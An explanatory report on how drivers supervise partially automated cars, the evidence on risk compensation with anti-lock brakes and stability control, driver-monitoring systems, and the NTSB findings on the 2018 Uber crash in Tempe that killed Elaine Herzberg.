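Crash records contain little information about where drivers were looking, so IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist. According to its corrected figures, after a month with Pilot Assist they were more than three times as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or adjusting controls on the console, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

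In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed three groups totalling 29 drivers, all using the same car model. All were commuters in the Boston area, and most had never used adaptive cruise control. In two of the groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to do something distracting or let go of the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did so often from the start. Its drivers held a phone for 9% of their total motorway driving time, with or without automation, compared with 1.9% and 0.8% in the other two groups.

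In training, the first two groups heard mostly about the system's limits, while the third heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. This could explain why the third group was less attentive so early, but each group had only nine or ten people, so one or two habitual phone users would also make a large difference.

Drivers also chose when to turn the automation on. Someone who already wants to answer a message may switch on Pilot Assist first. In that case, the automation did not create the wish to use the phone, though it may have made using it easier. With experience, people may learn to save the system for easy stretches of road, where looking away is less risky. The trial shows that people paid less attention while supervising the car, but not how many crashes resulted.

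Simulators can give every driver the same hazard at the same moment. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people started to brake or steer significantly later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised the car than when they drove it. Most people driving manually acted before a hazard became urgent.

Looking at the road is not always enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 people on a track at Volvo Cars, who supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag directly ahead that the automation did not avoid.

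Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch of expectations, in which drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

This result differs from a vigilance decrement because the drivers were paying attention. After half an hour of good driving, a driver can reasonably expect the car to brake for an obstacle, and by the time it's clear that it won't, there may be no time left to brake. The test itself may have made the result worse, since people on a test track may assume that the experimenters would keep them safe, and a driver might decide that a rubbish bag is harmless. But a watcher who misses more than a quarter of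 failures while paying attention would be a poor backup even if a perfect camera made sure they never looked away.

Holding the wheel may still help. In the simulator experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, 10 of 13 supervisors with their hands off the wheel did not react to the first obstacle, compared with 2 of 13 who had to keep a hand on it. Holding the wheel may have reminded people that steering was still their job, or simply made it obvious what to do. It did not make them look at the road more, since both groups were distracted for about the same share of the drive. At the second obstacle, a minute later, only two people in each group failed to react. They had just seen the automation fail, which drivers on real roads rarely see shortly before they need to react.

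### Evidence that drivers cope

Some field data are more favourable to partial automation. Cicchino cites a study by LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) of people driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise, General Motors' partial automation system. In similar conditions, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than when people drove manually or with adaptive cruise control alone. Hard braking often means someone noticed a problem late, so less of it could be a sign of safer driving. Adaptive cruise control also tends to keep a longer gap than a person would, which leaves more room for error.

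But drivers may turn Super Cruise off when traffic becomes difficult, and any hard braking that follows then counts as manual driving. Drivers also do not brake hard for hazards they do not notice. In 2022, Leslie and colleagues compared motorway crashes and did not find a meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors vehicles with and without Super Cruise.

A 2019 study of Tesla's Autopilot by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT was similarly favourable. They recorded owners driving their Teslas and examined what happened when Autopilot was switched off, including in situations it could not handle well. They concluded that the drivers had kept "functional vigilance", meaning they could still recognise trouble and take over. The drivers had long experience of the system, which makes the result harder to dismiss than one from a short test in an unfamiliar car.

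The favourable and unfavourable results may both be right. A system that often needs small corrections gives its driver plenty of practice at catching errors, much as people in Parasuraman's experiment kept checking an automated routine whose reliability changed. Drivers can look at their phones more often and still handle these small errors, because a quick glance at the road is enough most of the time. The failures that matter most, such as driving at 70 mph towards a stationary vehicle without braking, are rare, and a few thousand ordinary takeovers are little evidence of how well people respond to such failures.

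### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers try to make supervision more dependable by adding a system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The simplest version senses small forces on the steering wheel and warns drivers who let go. More advanced versions track the driver's head or eyes with a camera.

IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) argued that neither method is foolproof and recommended using several at once. If the driver's attention wanders, the car should first show a brief visual reminder, then add a sound or vibration, and then use all three together. If that fails, it should pulse the brakes, and finally turn on the hazard lights and slow to a stop. The car should then lock the driver out of partial automation for the rest of the trip. No manufacturer did all of this in 2020. In 2024, IIHS began rating how well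 partial automation systems guard against inattention.

The Volvo trial suggests that a hands-on-wheel warning may achieve little. The third group's cars had an updated warning that turned from amber to red and sounded increasingly urgent tones, yet this group used phones the most. A sensor in the wheel can't detect that someone is reading a message with one hand on the wheel. One driver in that group also steered with a leg for stretches of more than 20 seconds, though lane centring was off at the time.

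Cameras come closer to measuring attention, but they have missed inattention in fatal crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024, each involving a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise. This system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads while a camera monitors where they look. In San Antonio, the Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph, killing the driver of the stationary car. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit, killing the drivers of both stationary cars. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

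The San Antonio driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's central screen and only briefly at the road. Each glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so the system did not measure how little the driver had watched the road overall. In Philadelphia, the driver had probably been using a phone. Investigators later found that the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in the same line of sight, so a driver could use a phone there without triggering an alert.

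Both crashes resemble Victor's test. In each case, the driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary vehicle just before the Ford reached it. This leaves very little time to react, even for someone driving manually. In Philadelphia, the driver who swerved then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Other factors also contributed. The Ford's driver in Philadelphia was impaired and speeding, and the driver of the stationary car in San Antonio was impaired by alcohol. These two crashes don't show how often BlueCruise prevents crashes.

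The emergency brakes did not make up for the drivers' inattention. NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the capability of the Fords' systems because of the stationary vehicle, high speed and darkness. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers disable emergency braking. Uber had switched off the same backup in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A US rule finalised in 2024 will require nearly all new cars to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph, in daylight and in the dark. The deadline is September 2029, but Mueller notes that the regulator wants to postpone it to 2031.

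The US still has no equivalent standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB has called for one, and for changes to BlueCruise to improve drivers' attention and reduce speeding. A system that added up glances over a longer period would address the San Antonio problem but not the one Victor and colleagues identified, because a camera can record that a driver is looking at a stationary car but not that the driver expects the automation to brake for it.

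Some manufacturers try to keep drivers involved, rather than regaining their attention after it has wandered. What Mueller calls cooperative steering lets the driver make small adjustments within the lane without switching off lane centring. In 2020, IIHS criticised Tesla's Autopilot because a minor steering correction cancelled lane centring, which discouraged drivers from steering at all.

Driver monitoring can also be used when the human drives and the automation is the backup. Cabrall and colleagues tested an eye-tracking backup with two rules for when it should take over. Under the first rule, it took over whenever the driver looked away for too long. It slowed the car each time and was in control for 56% of the drive. Under the second rule, it took over only if the driver was distracted and the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. This reduced its time in control to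 17% of the drive, and average satisfaction among drivers who could see the backup's status rose from 3.9 to 6.3 out of 10.

However, drivers under the more selective rule hit an obstacle in 33 of 50 encounters, compared with 12 of 52 under the rule that took over more readily. Because of the experiment's technical faults and the difference in speed, this comparison is not a fair test of the idea. But it does show how hard it is to design a backup that stays out of the driver's way and still acts in time.

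## Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis and whether protected drivers take more risks

The crash figures for emergency braking don't show whether drivers have become less careful. Long before such systems existed, researchers suspected that protection makes drivers less careful. In 1938 James Gibson and Laurence Crooks argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn that they could stop in a shorter distance and would leave correspondingly less room (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*).

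Risk compensation means behaving less carefully because one feels better protected. It differs from the complacency of Skitka's students, who stopped checking their gauges. A driver who compensates chooses to take more risk, for example by driving faster or following more closely, but may watch the road as carefully as ever, whereas a complacent driver may pay less attention without changing speed or distance.

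Anti-lock brakes gave researchers an early chance to test the idea on an automatic system. If a driver brakes so hard that the wheels stop turning, the tyres slide and the car no longer responds to the steering wheel. An anti-lock system detects that a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies the brake pressure many times a second to keep the wheel turning. The system is human-primary because the driver still decides when to brake. It can only correct how the driver brakes, so it does nothing if the driver has not seen the hazard.

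### The taxi experiment

In the early 1980s few cars had anti-lock brakes, although the brakes had done very well in tests. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe randomly assigning a sample of Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without them. Random assignment matters because cautious people may be more willing to pay for a safety feature, which would make it look more effective than it is. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

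Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, gave a fuller account of the results in his book *Target Risk* (1994). The company's taxis had 747 accidents in the three years. Cabs with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had somewhat fewer accidents that were the taxi driver's fault and clearly more that were not.

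Shorter stopping distances, rather than the taxi drivers' behavior, may explain some of that pattern, because a car that stops sooner gives the car behind less room to stop. Leonard Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, found this effect in American crash records. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind.

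The drivers with anti-lock brakes did behave differently, though. The researchers put accelerometers in ten cabs with anti-lock brakes and ten without, did not tell the drivers, and recorded 3,276 hours of driving. Extremely hard braking was more common in the cabs with anti-lock brakes. Observers also posed as passengers on 113 trips along a set route, without knowing which brakes each cab had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately, left a shorter clear distance ahead and merged less smoothly. They also got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision, and they drove faster at one of the four points where the researchers measured speed.

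The hard braking is the weakest of this evidence, since anti-lock brakes can slow a car more sharply on a slippery road even if the driver presses the pedal the same way. But better brakes cannot make a driver wander within a lane or take a bend more sharply. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including inattention caused by feeling safer, so the Munich results probably reflect both risk compensation and complacency.

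In another year of data, cabs with and without anti-lock brakes again had similar accident rates, but the rate for the whole company had fallen sharply. The company had begun to make drivers pay part of the repair costs and had threatened to dismiss those with particularly bad records. Wilde concluded that changing drivers' motivation had reduced accidents, although changing their equipment had not.

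The fall is less conclusive than the comparison between cabs, because the new rule applied to everyone and there was no similar company without it to compare against. Drivers who have to pay for damage also have a reason not to report it. Wilde acknowledges in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) that schemes rewarding people for having no accidents lead to under-reporting, though only of minor accidents. Minor accidents would be common in a taxi company's records.

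Researchers also disagree about whether the brakes reduced harm in Munich. Evans thought the study suggested a net reduction, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. Wilde reported that accidents were equally severe with and without anti-lock brakes.

### Wilde, Peltzman and partial compensation

Wilde used the Munich study to support a much broader theory, risk homeostasis. According to this theory, people have a target level of risk, which they accept in exchange for benefits such as getting somewhere sooner, and they adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. Wilde compared this to a thermostat. Opening a window cools the house until the heating brings it back to the set temperature, and only changing the setting has a lasting effect. Similarly, a safety device can have a lasting effect on accidents only if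 it changes the amount of risk people want to take.

The theory concerns accidents per hour on the road, or per person, so it allows accidents per mile to fall. If a new device halves the risk of each mile and people respond by covering twice as many miles in an hour, their hourly risk stays the same, and the benefit they get is greater mobility.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman had been similarly pessimistic about the seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection that the US began to require in new cars in the 1960s. He analysed accidents from 1947 to 1972 and concluded that these rules had not reduced the road death rate, and that some of the harm had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. He suggested that protection makes fast or reckless driving less dangerous for the driver, so people do more of it.

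As Vrolix points out, Peltzman's theory does not predict how much more risk protected drivers will take. Just as people may buy only a little more of something when its price falls, a driver could speed up slightly and still be much safer than before. The claim that drivers cancel out the whole benefit rests on Peltzman's data, in which a later reanalysis found numerous errors. Robert Crandall and John Graham extended the analysis to 1981 and found signs that pedestrians and cyclists were at greater risk, but the increase was much too small to outweigh the lives saved inside cars.

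US road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, which is also hard to reconcile with a fixed target. Wilde could reply that people's target fell over the same period. But the theory does not explain how people set their target, or how anyone could measure it separately from the accident rate, so he could give the same reply whenever a safety measure works.

One of Wilde's favourite examples is Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell at first, then returned to their earlier trend as drivers found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people take more care when they feel less safe. It does not show that they always return to the same level of risk, because the switch gave them no lasting protection that they could have offset by driving less carefully.

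*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a 2023 study from the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation, in which a protective behaviour leads to a riskier one, from risk homeostasis, a proposed psychological mechanism that keeps perceived risk constant. The study found that people came closer to someone wearing a mask, but that any compensation was at best partial. Most later research on safety measures is also consistent with partial compensation, with changes in behaviour generally cancelling less than half of the direct benefit.

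### When people compensate

If compensation is usually partial, it matters in practice which systems provoke it. In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund proposed four conditions for compensation, which Vrolix sets out. People have to notice the protection. It has to affect them, by making them feel safer or by changing how the car handles. They need a reason to trade some of the added safety for something else. They must also be free to change their behaviour, without tight control by police or an employer.

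The Munich taxi drivers met all four conditions. They knew which brakes they had and could feel the difference whenever they braked hard. A driver who finished one trip sooner could look for another fare, and nobody enforced the distance drivers kept from the car in front. The new rule on repair costs changed only the third condition, by making risky driving more expensive.

Airbags differ from anti-lock brakes because a driver gets no feedback from an airbag until a crash. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* makes the same distinction between better brakes, which invite people to drive faster, and shatterproof windscreens, which do not. Several studies that Vrolix reviews found that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents accidents than for equipment that only makes them less harmful. However, Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight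 again* reports that researchers at Purdue University found no reduction in accidents or injuries from either airbags or anti-lock brakes in Washington State. They blamed more aggressive driving in both cases.

By these standards, emergency braking should lead drivers to take few extra risks. It does nothing on most trips, so drivers rarely feel its effect, and it does not make the car handle any better for those who speed up. Adaptive cruise control and lane centring, by contrast, are noticeable all the time and free the driver to do other things.

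*Perceived risk and behavioural feedback* recommends that safety programmes reduce the actual risk as much as possible while changing the perceived risk as little as possible. That is good advice for a system that works by itself, but it can backfire if the driver has to cooperate, because people have fewer chances to learn how to use a backup they rarely notice. When anti-lock brakes activate, the pedal pulses under the driver's foot. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes a US telephone survey in which drivers often misinterpreted this feedback, and some said they would react in ways that could be dangerous.

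### Anti-lock brakes in ordinary cars

Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of the company's models that were sold without anti-lock brakes in 1991 and with them as standard in 1992. The comparison was unusually clean because buyers of the later cars had not chosen the brakes as an extra. Wheels lock more easily on wet roads, so if the brakes worked, the 1992 cars should have had a smaller share of their crashes there.

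In Texas, wet roads accounted for 20.0% of crashes involving the 1991 cars and 15.7% of those involving the 1992 cars, so the ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 26% lower for the newer cars. Among other cars, the ratio was also about 10% lower for 1992 models than for 1991 models. After allowing for this, Evans attributed an 18% reduction in the ratio to anti-lock brakes. Across five states, the reduction was 10%.

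This method can miss risk compensation. If drivers with anti-lock brakes became equally careless on wet and dry roads, both kinds of crash would increase by the same proportion and the ratio would not change. The 10% reduction suggests that the brakes help on wet roads, but not that the cars crashed less overall.

Other studies found that anti-lock brakes prevented some kinds of crash but apparently caused others. An early analysis by Charles Kahane of NHTSA, which Mazzae and colleagues summarise, found fewer collisions between vehicles on wet roads but more crashes in which a single car left the road.

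| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle in front, wet roads | −32% | Evans |
| Being hit from behind, wet roads | +30% | Evans |
| Hitting a pedestrian | −22% | Evans |
| Rolling over | +39% | Evans |
| Fatal crashes between vehicles, wet roads | −24% | Kahane |
| Fatal crashes in which one car leaves the road | +28% | Kahane |

Insurance records were also mixed. In Canada, cars with anti-lock brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% more severe, so the total cost would have been almost the same. The Highway Loss Data Institute found no change in the frequency or severity of crashes.

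To find out whether faster driving was to blame, Mazzae and colleagues measured the speed of passing cars at several sites in Ohio, filmed their licence plates and looked up whether each car had anti-lock brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher average speed at every site, but on both wet and dry roads the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that drivers do not adapt their behaviour to anti-lock brakes in the real world.

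Speed alone cannot settle whether protected drivers take more risks. The Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes were faster than those without at only one of four measuring points. The clearer differences were in how their drivers cornered, merged and kept their distance, which roadside speed measurements would not have captured.

Still, Hedlund's first condition gives a good reason to expect less compensation in Ohio than in Munich. The US telephone survey found that many drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did, or even whether their own car had them. Drivers who do know may behave differently. In a closed-course experiment, one group heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised with them. This group drove faster and braked later than a group with ordinary brakes and no explanation.

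NHTSA's researchers also looked for causes other than risk compensation. One possible cause was that drivers were swerving too hard in emergencies. When a frightened driver brakes and steers hard with ordinary brakes, the front wheels lock and the car slides more or less straight on. With anti-lock brakes, the car follows the steering and may leave the road. On a test track, drivers did sometimes steer too much, but few left the road as a result. The anti-lock brakes performed well on almost every surface, but on loose gravel cars took 27% further to stop.

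TRL, a British transport research laboratory, reported an increase in accidents among older men and women driving cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. One explanation it considered was that younger men are physically better able to press the pedal hard enough. If so, the increase occurred because the system needed a harder press than some drivers could manage, and it had little to do with drivers taking more risks.

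The US results also fit the compensation theory poorly, because they improved over time. Under the theory, the benefits should have faded as drivers learned what their brakes could do and compensated more. By 2000, NHTSA's analysis of newer crashes found that anti-lock brakes helped to prevent most types of crash, including those in which a car runs off the road, although side impacts were still more common.

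Motorcyclists are another counterexample. They are very likely to notice anti-lock brakes, because a locked front wheel can throw them off, and they have as much reason and freedom to ride faster as anyone. Yet IIHS found in 2010 that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than the same models without them. Careful riders may have been more likely to buy the brakes, which would exaggerate the benefit. But buyers would have to differ greatly from other riders to produce this result if riders had cancelled out the brakes' benefit by taking more risks.

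### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control uses much of the same equipment as anti-lock brakes, but it corrects a car that isn't following the driver's steering. Sensors compare the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. The driver needs no special skill and may notice only a flashing dashboard light.

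Stability control has had far better results than anti-lock brakes. In 2010 Charles Farmer of IIHS estimated that it reduced the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 49% and of a fatal multiple-vehicle crash by 20%. Kahane had found that single-vehicle crashes were more common with anti-lock brakes.

This fits Hedlund's conditions, because drivers have few chances to discover how much protection they have. But stability control is also a stronger backup, because it acts whether or not the driver brakes, and loss of control is a common cause of fatal crashes. A driver who took bends faster because of it might still be safer. The crash figures rule out complete compensation, but we can't tell from them whether drivers compensate a little or not at all.

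### Following distance and attention with warning systems

To observe compensation directly, researchers have to record how the same people drive with and without a backup. The University of Michigan did this for the US government in the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) trial, which reported in 2011. The university lent cars to 108 drivers for about six weeks each. The cars warned of an imminent collision ahead, a drift out of the lane, a vehicle alongside during a lane change and a bend taken too fast. They gave no warnings for the first 12 days, so that researchers could record how each person normally drove.

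Once the warnings were on, drivers drifted out of their lane about half as often, 7.6 times per 100 miles compared with 14.6 before. They also signalled more often when they changed lanes. The car treated an unsignalled lane change as a possible drift, so it could warn a driver who forgot to signal. In this case the backup made people more careful, because it corrected a bad habit each time.

The trial found no increase in secondary tasks such as using a phone, so there was no sign of complacency on that measure. But with warnings, drivers spent 24% of their following time within one second of the vehicle in front, up from 21% without them. This may be slight risk compensation, since a driver who expects a warning may feel comfortable following more closely. The weeks with warnings always came second, so the change could also have come from people driving more boldly as they got used to a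 borrowed car.

By contrast, drivers in the European trial euroFOT, which reported in 2012 and used about a thousand vehicles, spent less time very close to the vehicle in front when they had both collision warnings and adaptive cruise control. This is weak evidence about risk compensation, though, because adaptive cruise control sets the gap itself.

Neither trial lasted long enough to show how people drive after years with the same car. Research on other protective equipment is also inconsistent. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a 2023 study from Israel, cites one experiment in which cyclists rode no faster with a helmet and another in which only men rode faster. Compensation seems to depend on the person as well as the equipment, so the average effect could be zero even if a minority take much greater risks.

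### How much compensation would cancel the benefit

The break-even rule helps to explain why anti-lock brakes disappointed people while emergency braking did not. Before the Munich results, a study that Evans cites used German crash records to predict that fitting every car with anti-lock brakes could reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%. If the brakes prevent 10% of crashes, *b* is 0.9, and drivers' errors need to rise by only 11% to cancel the benefit, or by 18% if the brakes prevent 15%.

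The Munich cabs had about as many accidents with anti-lock brakes as without. If the German prediction also held for a taxi company's mostly minor accidents, its drivers must have made roughly 11% to 18% more errors. The true figure could be lower, because some of the extra accidents were probably other cars running into the back of a taxi that had stopped quickly. In the formula, those accidents are part of *f*, the failures that the backup itself causes. Drivers could have made that many more errors without becoming reckless, just by leaving slightly less room and taking bends slightly faster, much as the observers described.

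Emergency braking can offset a much larger rise in driver error than anti-lock brakes can. It reduces crashes into the vehicle in front by 49%, so drivers' errors would have to rise by 96% to bring the crash rate back to where it started. In the IVBSS trial, time spent within a second of the vehicle in front rose by about 14%. If errors rose by the same proportion, that could cancel most or all of the predicted benefit of anti-lock brakes, but it would only reduce the benefit of emergency braking from 49% to about 42%.

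The calculation assumes that the backup works equally well however people drive, which is more realistic for complacency than for risk compensation. When a driver looks down at a phone, the car's radar can still detect the vehicle ahead. But a driver who goes faster because the car has emergency braking also gives the system less time and distance to stop the car. Both *k* and *b* then rise, so a smaller change in behaviour can cancel the benefit.

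## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, where the car's own emergency braking was switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its self-driving software in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90, which comes with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person drove the car, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. That left one employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to catch the software's mistakes.

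Uber intended its software to eventually drive without human help on roads mapped in advance. While the software was experimental, Vasquez had much the same job as the driver of a partially automated car. Uber told its operators to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator. The car was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. It was dark, but the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing from the left, well away from the nearest pedestrian crossing.

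| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action | Operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane | Down |
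| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; holds back braking for one second | Returns to the road about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | On the road |
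| 0.02 | – | Operator turns the wheel, which switches the software off | On the road |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's past positions and predicted a path from the type of object alone. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Neither prediction fits a person walking across the road. Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, but the software could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

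By 1.2 seconds before impact, only very hard braking could have prevented the crash. In such emergencies, Uber's software paused for one second, which the company called action suppression. During the pause, the software checked that the hazard was real, and the operator had a chance to take over. No alarm sounded to alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake if it could still prevent a crash within the limits Uber had set. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

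The car travelled about 60 feet during the pause. It had just over 70 feet left when the pause began, and police measurements of the road's grip imply that it could have stopped in just under 70 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly. Removing the pause alone would have achieved far less, because Uber also limited how suddenly the software could brake. Within that limit, the car would still have been going at roughly 30 mph or more when it hit her.

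Uber introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. A car that does this may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though ordinary inattention by the other drivers could explain many of these. Uber accepted weaker braking in real emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on the operator to compensate.

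### Why Uber switched off the Volvo's braking

Uber and Volvo gave NTSB two reasons why their systems could not run together. The radars used the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals. The Volvo's brakes also could not prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake at once. A preliminary NTSB report in 2018, quoted in Fortune (2018), had given the vaguer explanation that Uber wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

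Uber resolved the conflict after the crash by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system should take priority. When it resumed testing on public roads nine months later, it kept the Volvo systems on while its own software drove.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle to estimate what its systems would have done in Tempe. The systems would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

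Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result with a real XC90 on a test track. When a motorised dummy pushed a bicycle across its path, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

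The simulation left out any benefit from the warning, which would have sounded about a second and a half before Vasquez looked up. The Volvo systems would therefore have backed up the operator as well as the software. They were also a fairly independent check on Uber's software, because they didn't share the path prediction and braking rules that had made it fail.

### The operator and the company's checks on her

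The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road during the first lap, about a quarter of an hour into the trip. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. A vigilance decrement doesn't explain the distraction well, because she was looking away long before monitoring would normally wear someone out.

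Nobody at Uber seems to have known how Vasquez behaved on those earlier trips. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Uber told investigators that managers checked videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Those checks caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It probably missed others, since it checked so rarely. Vasquez had no disciplinary record, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

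Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, still used two people.

The NTSB objected that the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the first of their responsibilities. Skitka's experiment gives some reason to doubt that a second person would have helped, since students working in pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. But her students were not breaking any rules, whereas Vasquez was watching television, which would have been much harder with a colleague in the next seat.

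In a statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg argued that Uber had been complacent too. Testing had gone well, so the company decided it no longer needed a dedicated observer. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Like an operator, a company can read too much into a good record, but its decision to check less affects every car.

### NTSB's findings and Uber's changes

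The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan.

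The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. Signs warned pedestrians not to cross there, but a decorative brick path across the central reservation looked like a walkway. The city later replaced the path with rocks.

Most of NTSB's recommendations aimed to have someone outside Uber check its backups. NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety reports from anyone testing automated vehicles, and to assess whether the testers had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of operators' attention. The reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. NTSB asked Arizona to require testers to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review it. It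 also asked an association of state vehicle regulators to encourage other states to do the same, and recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

Uber had already restarted testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two.

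Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake hard in an emergency without pausing first. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new, lower speeds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the updated software classified Herzberg correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is weaker evidence than the Volvo tests, because Uber had changed the software after studying this crash. In 2020 the company announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

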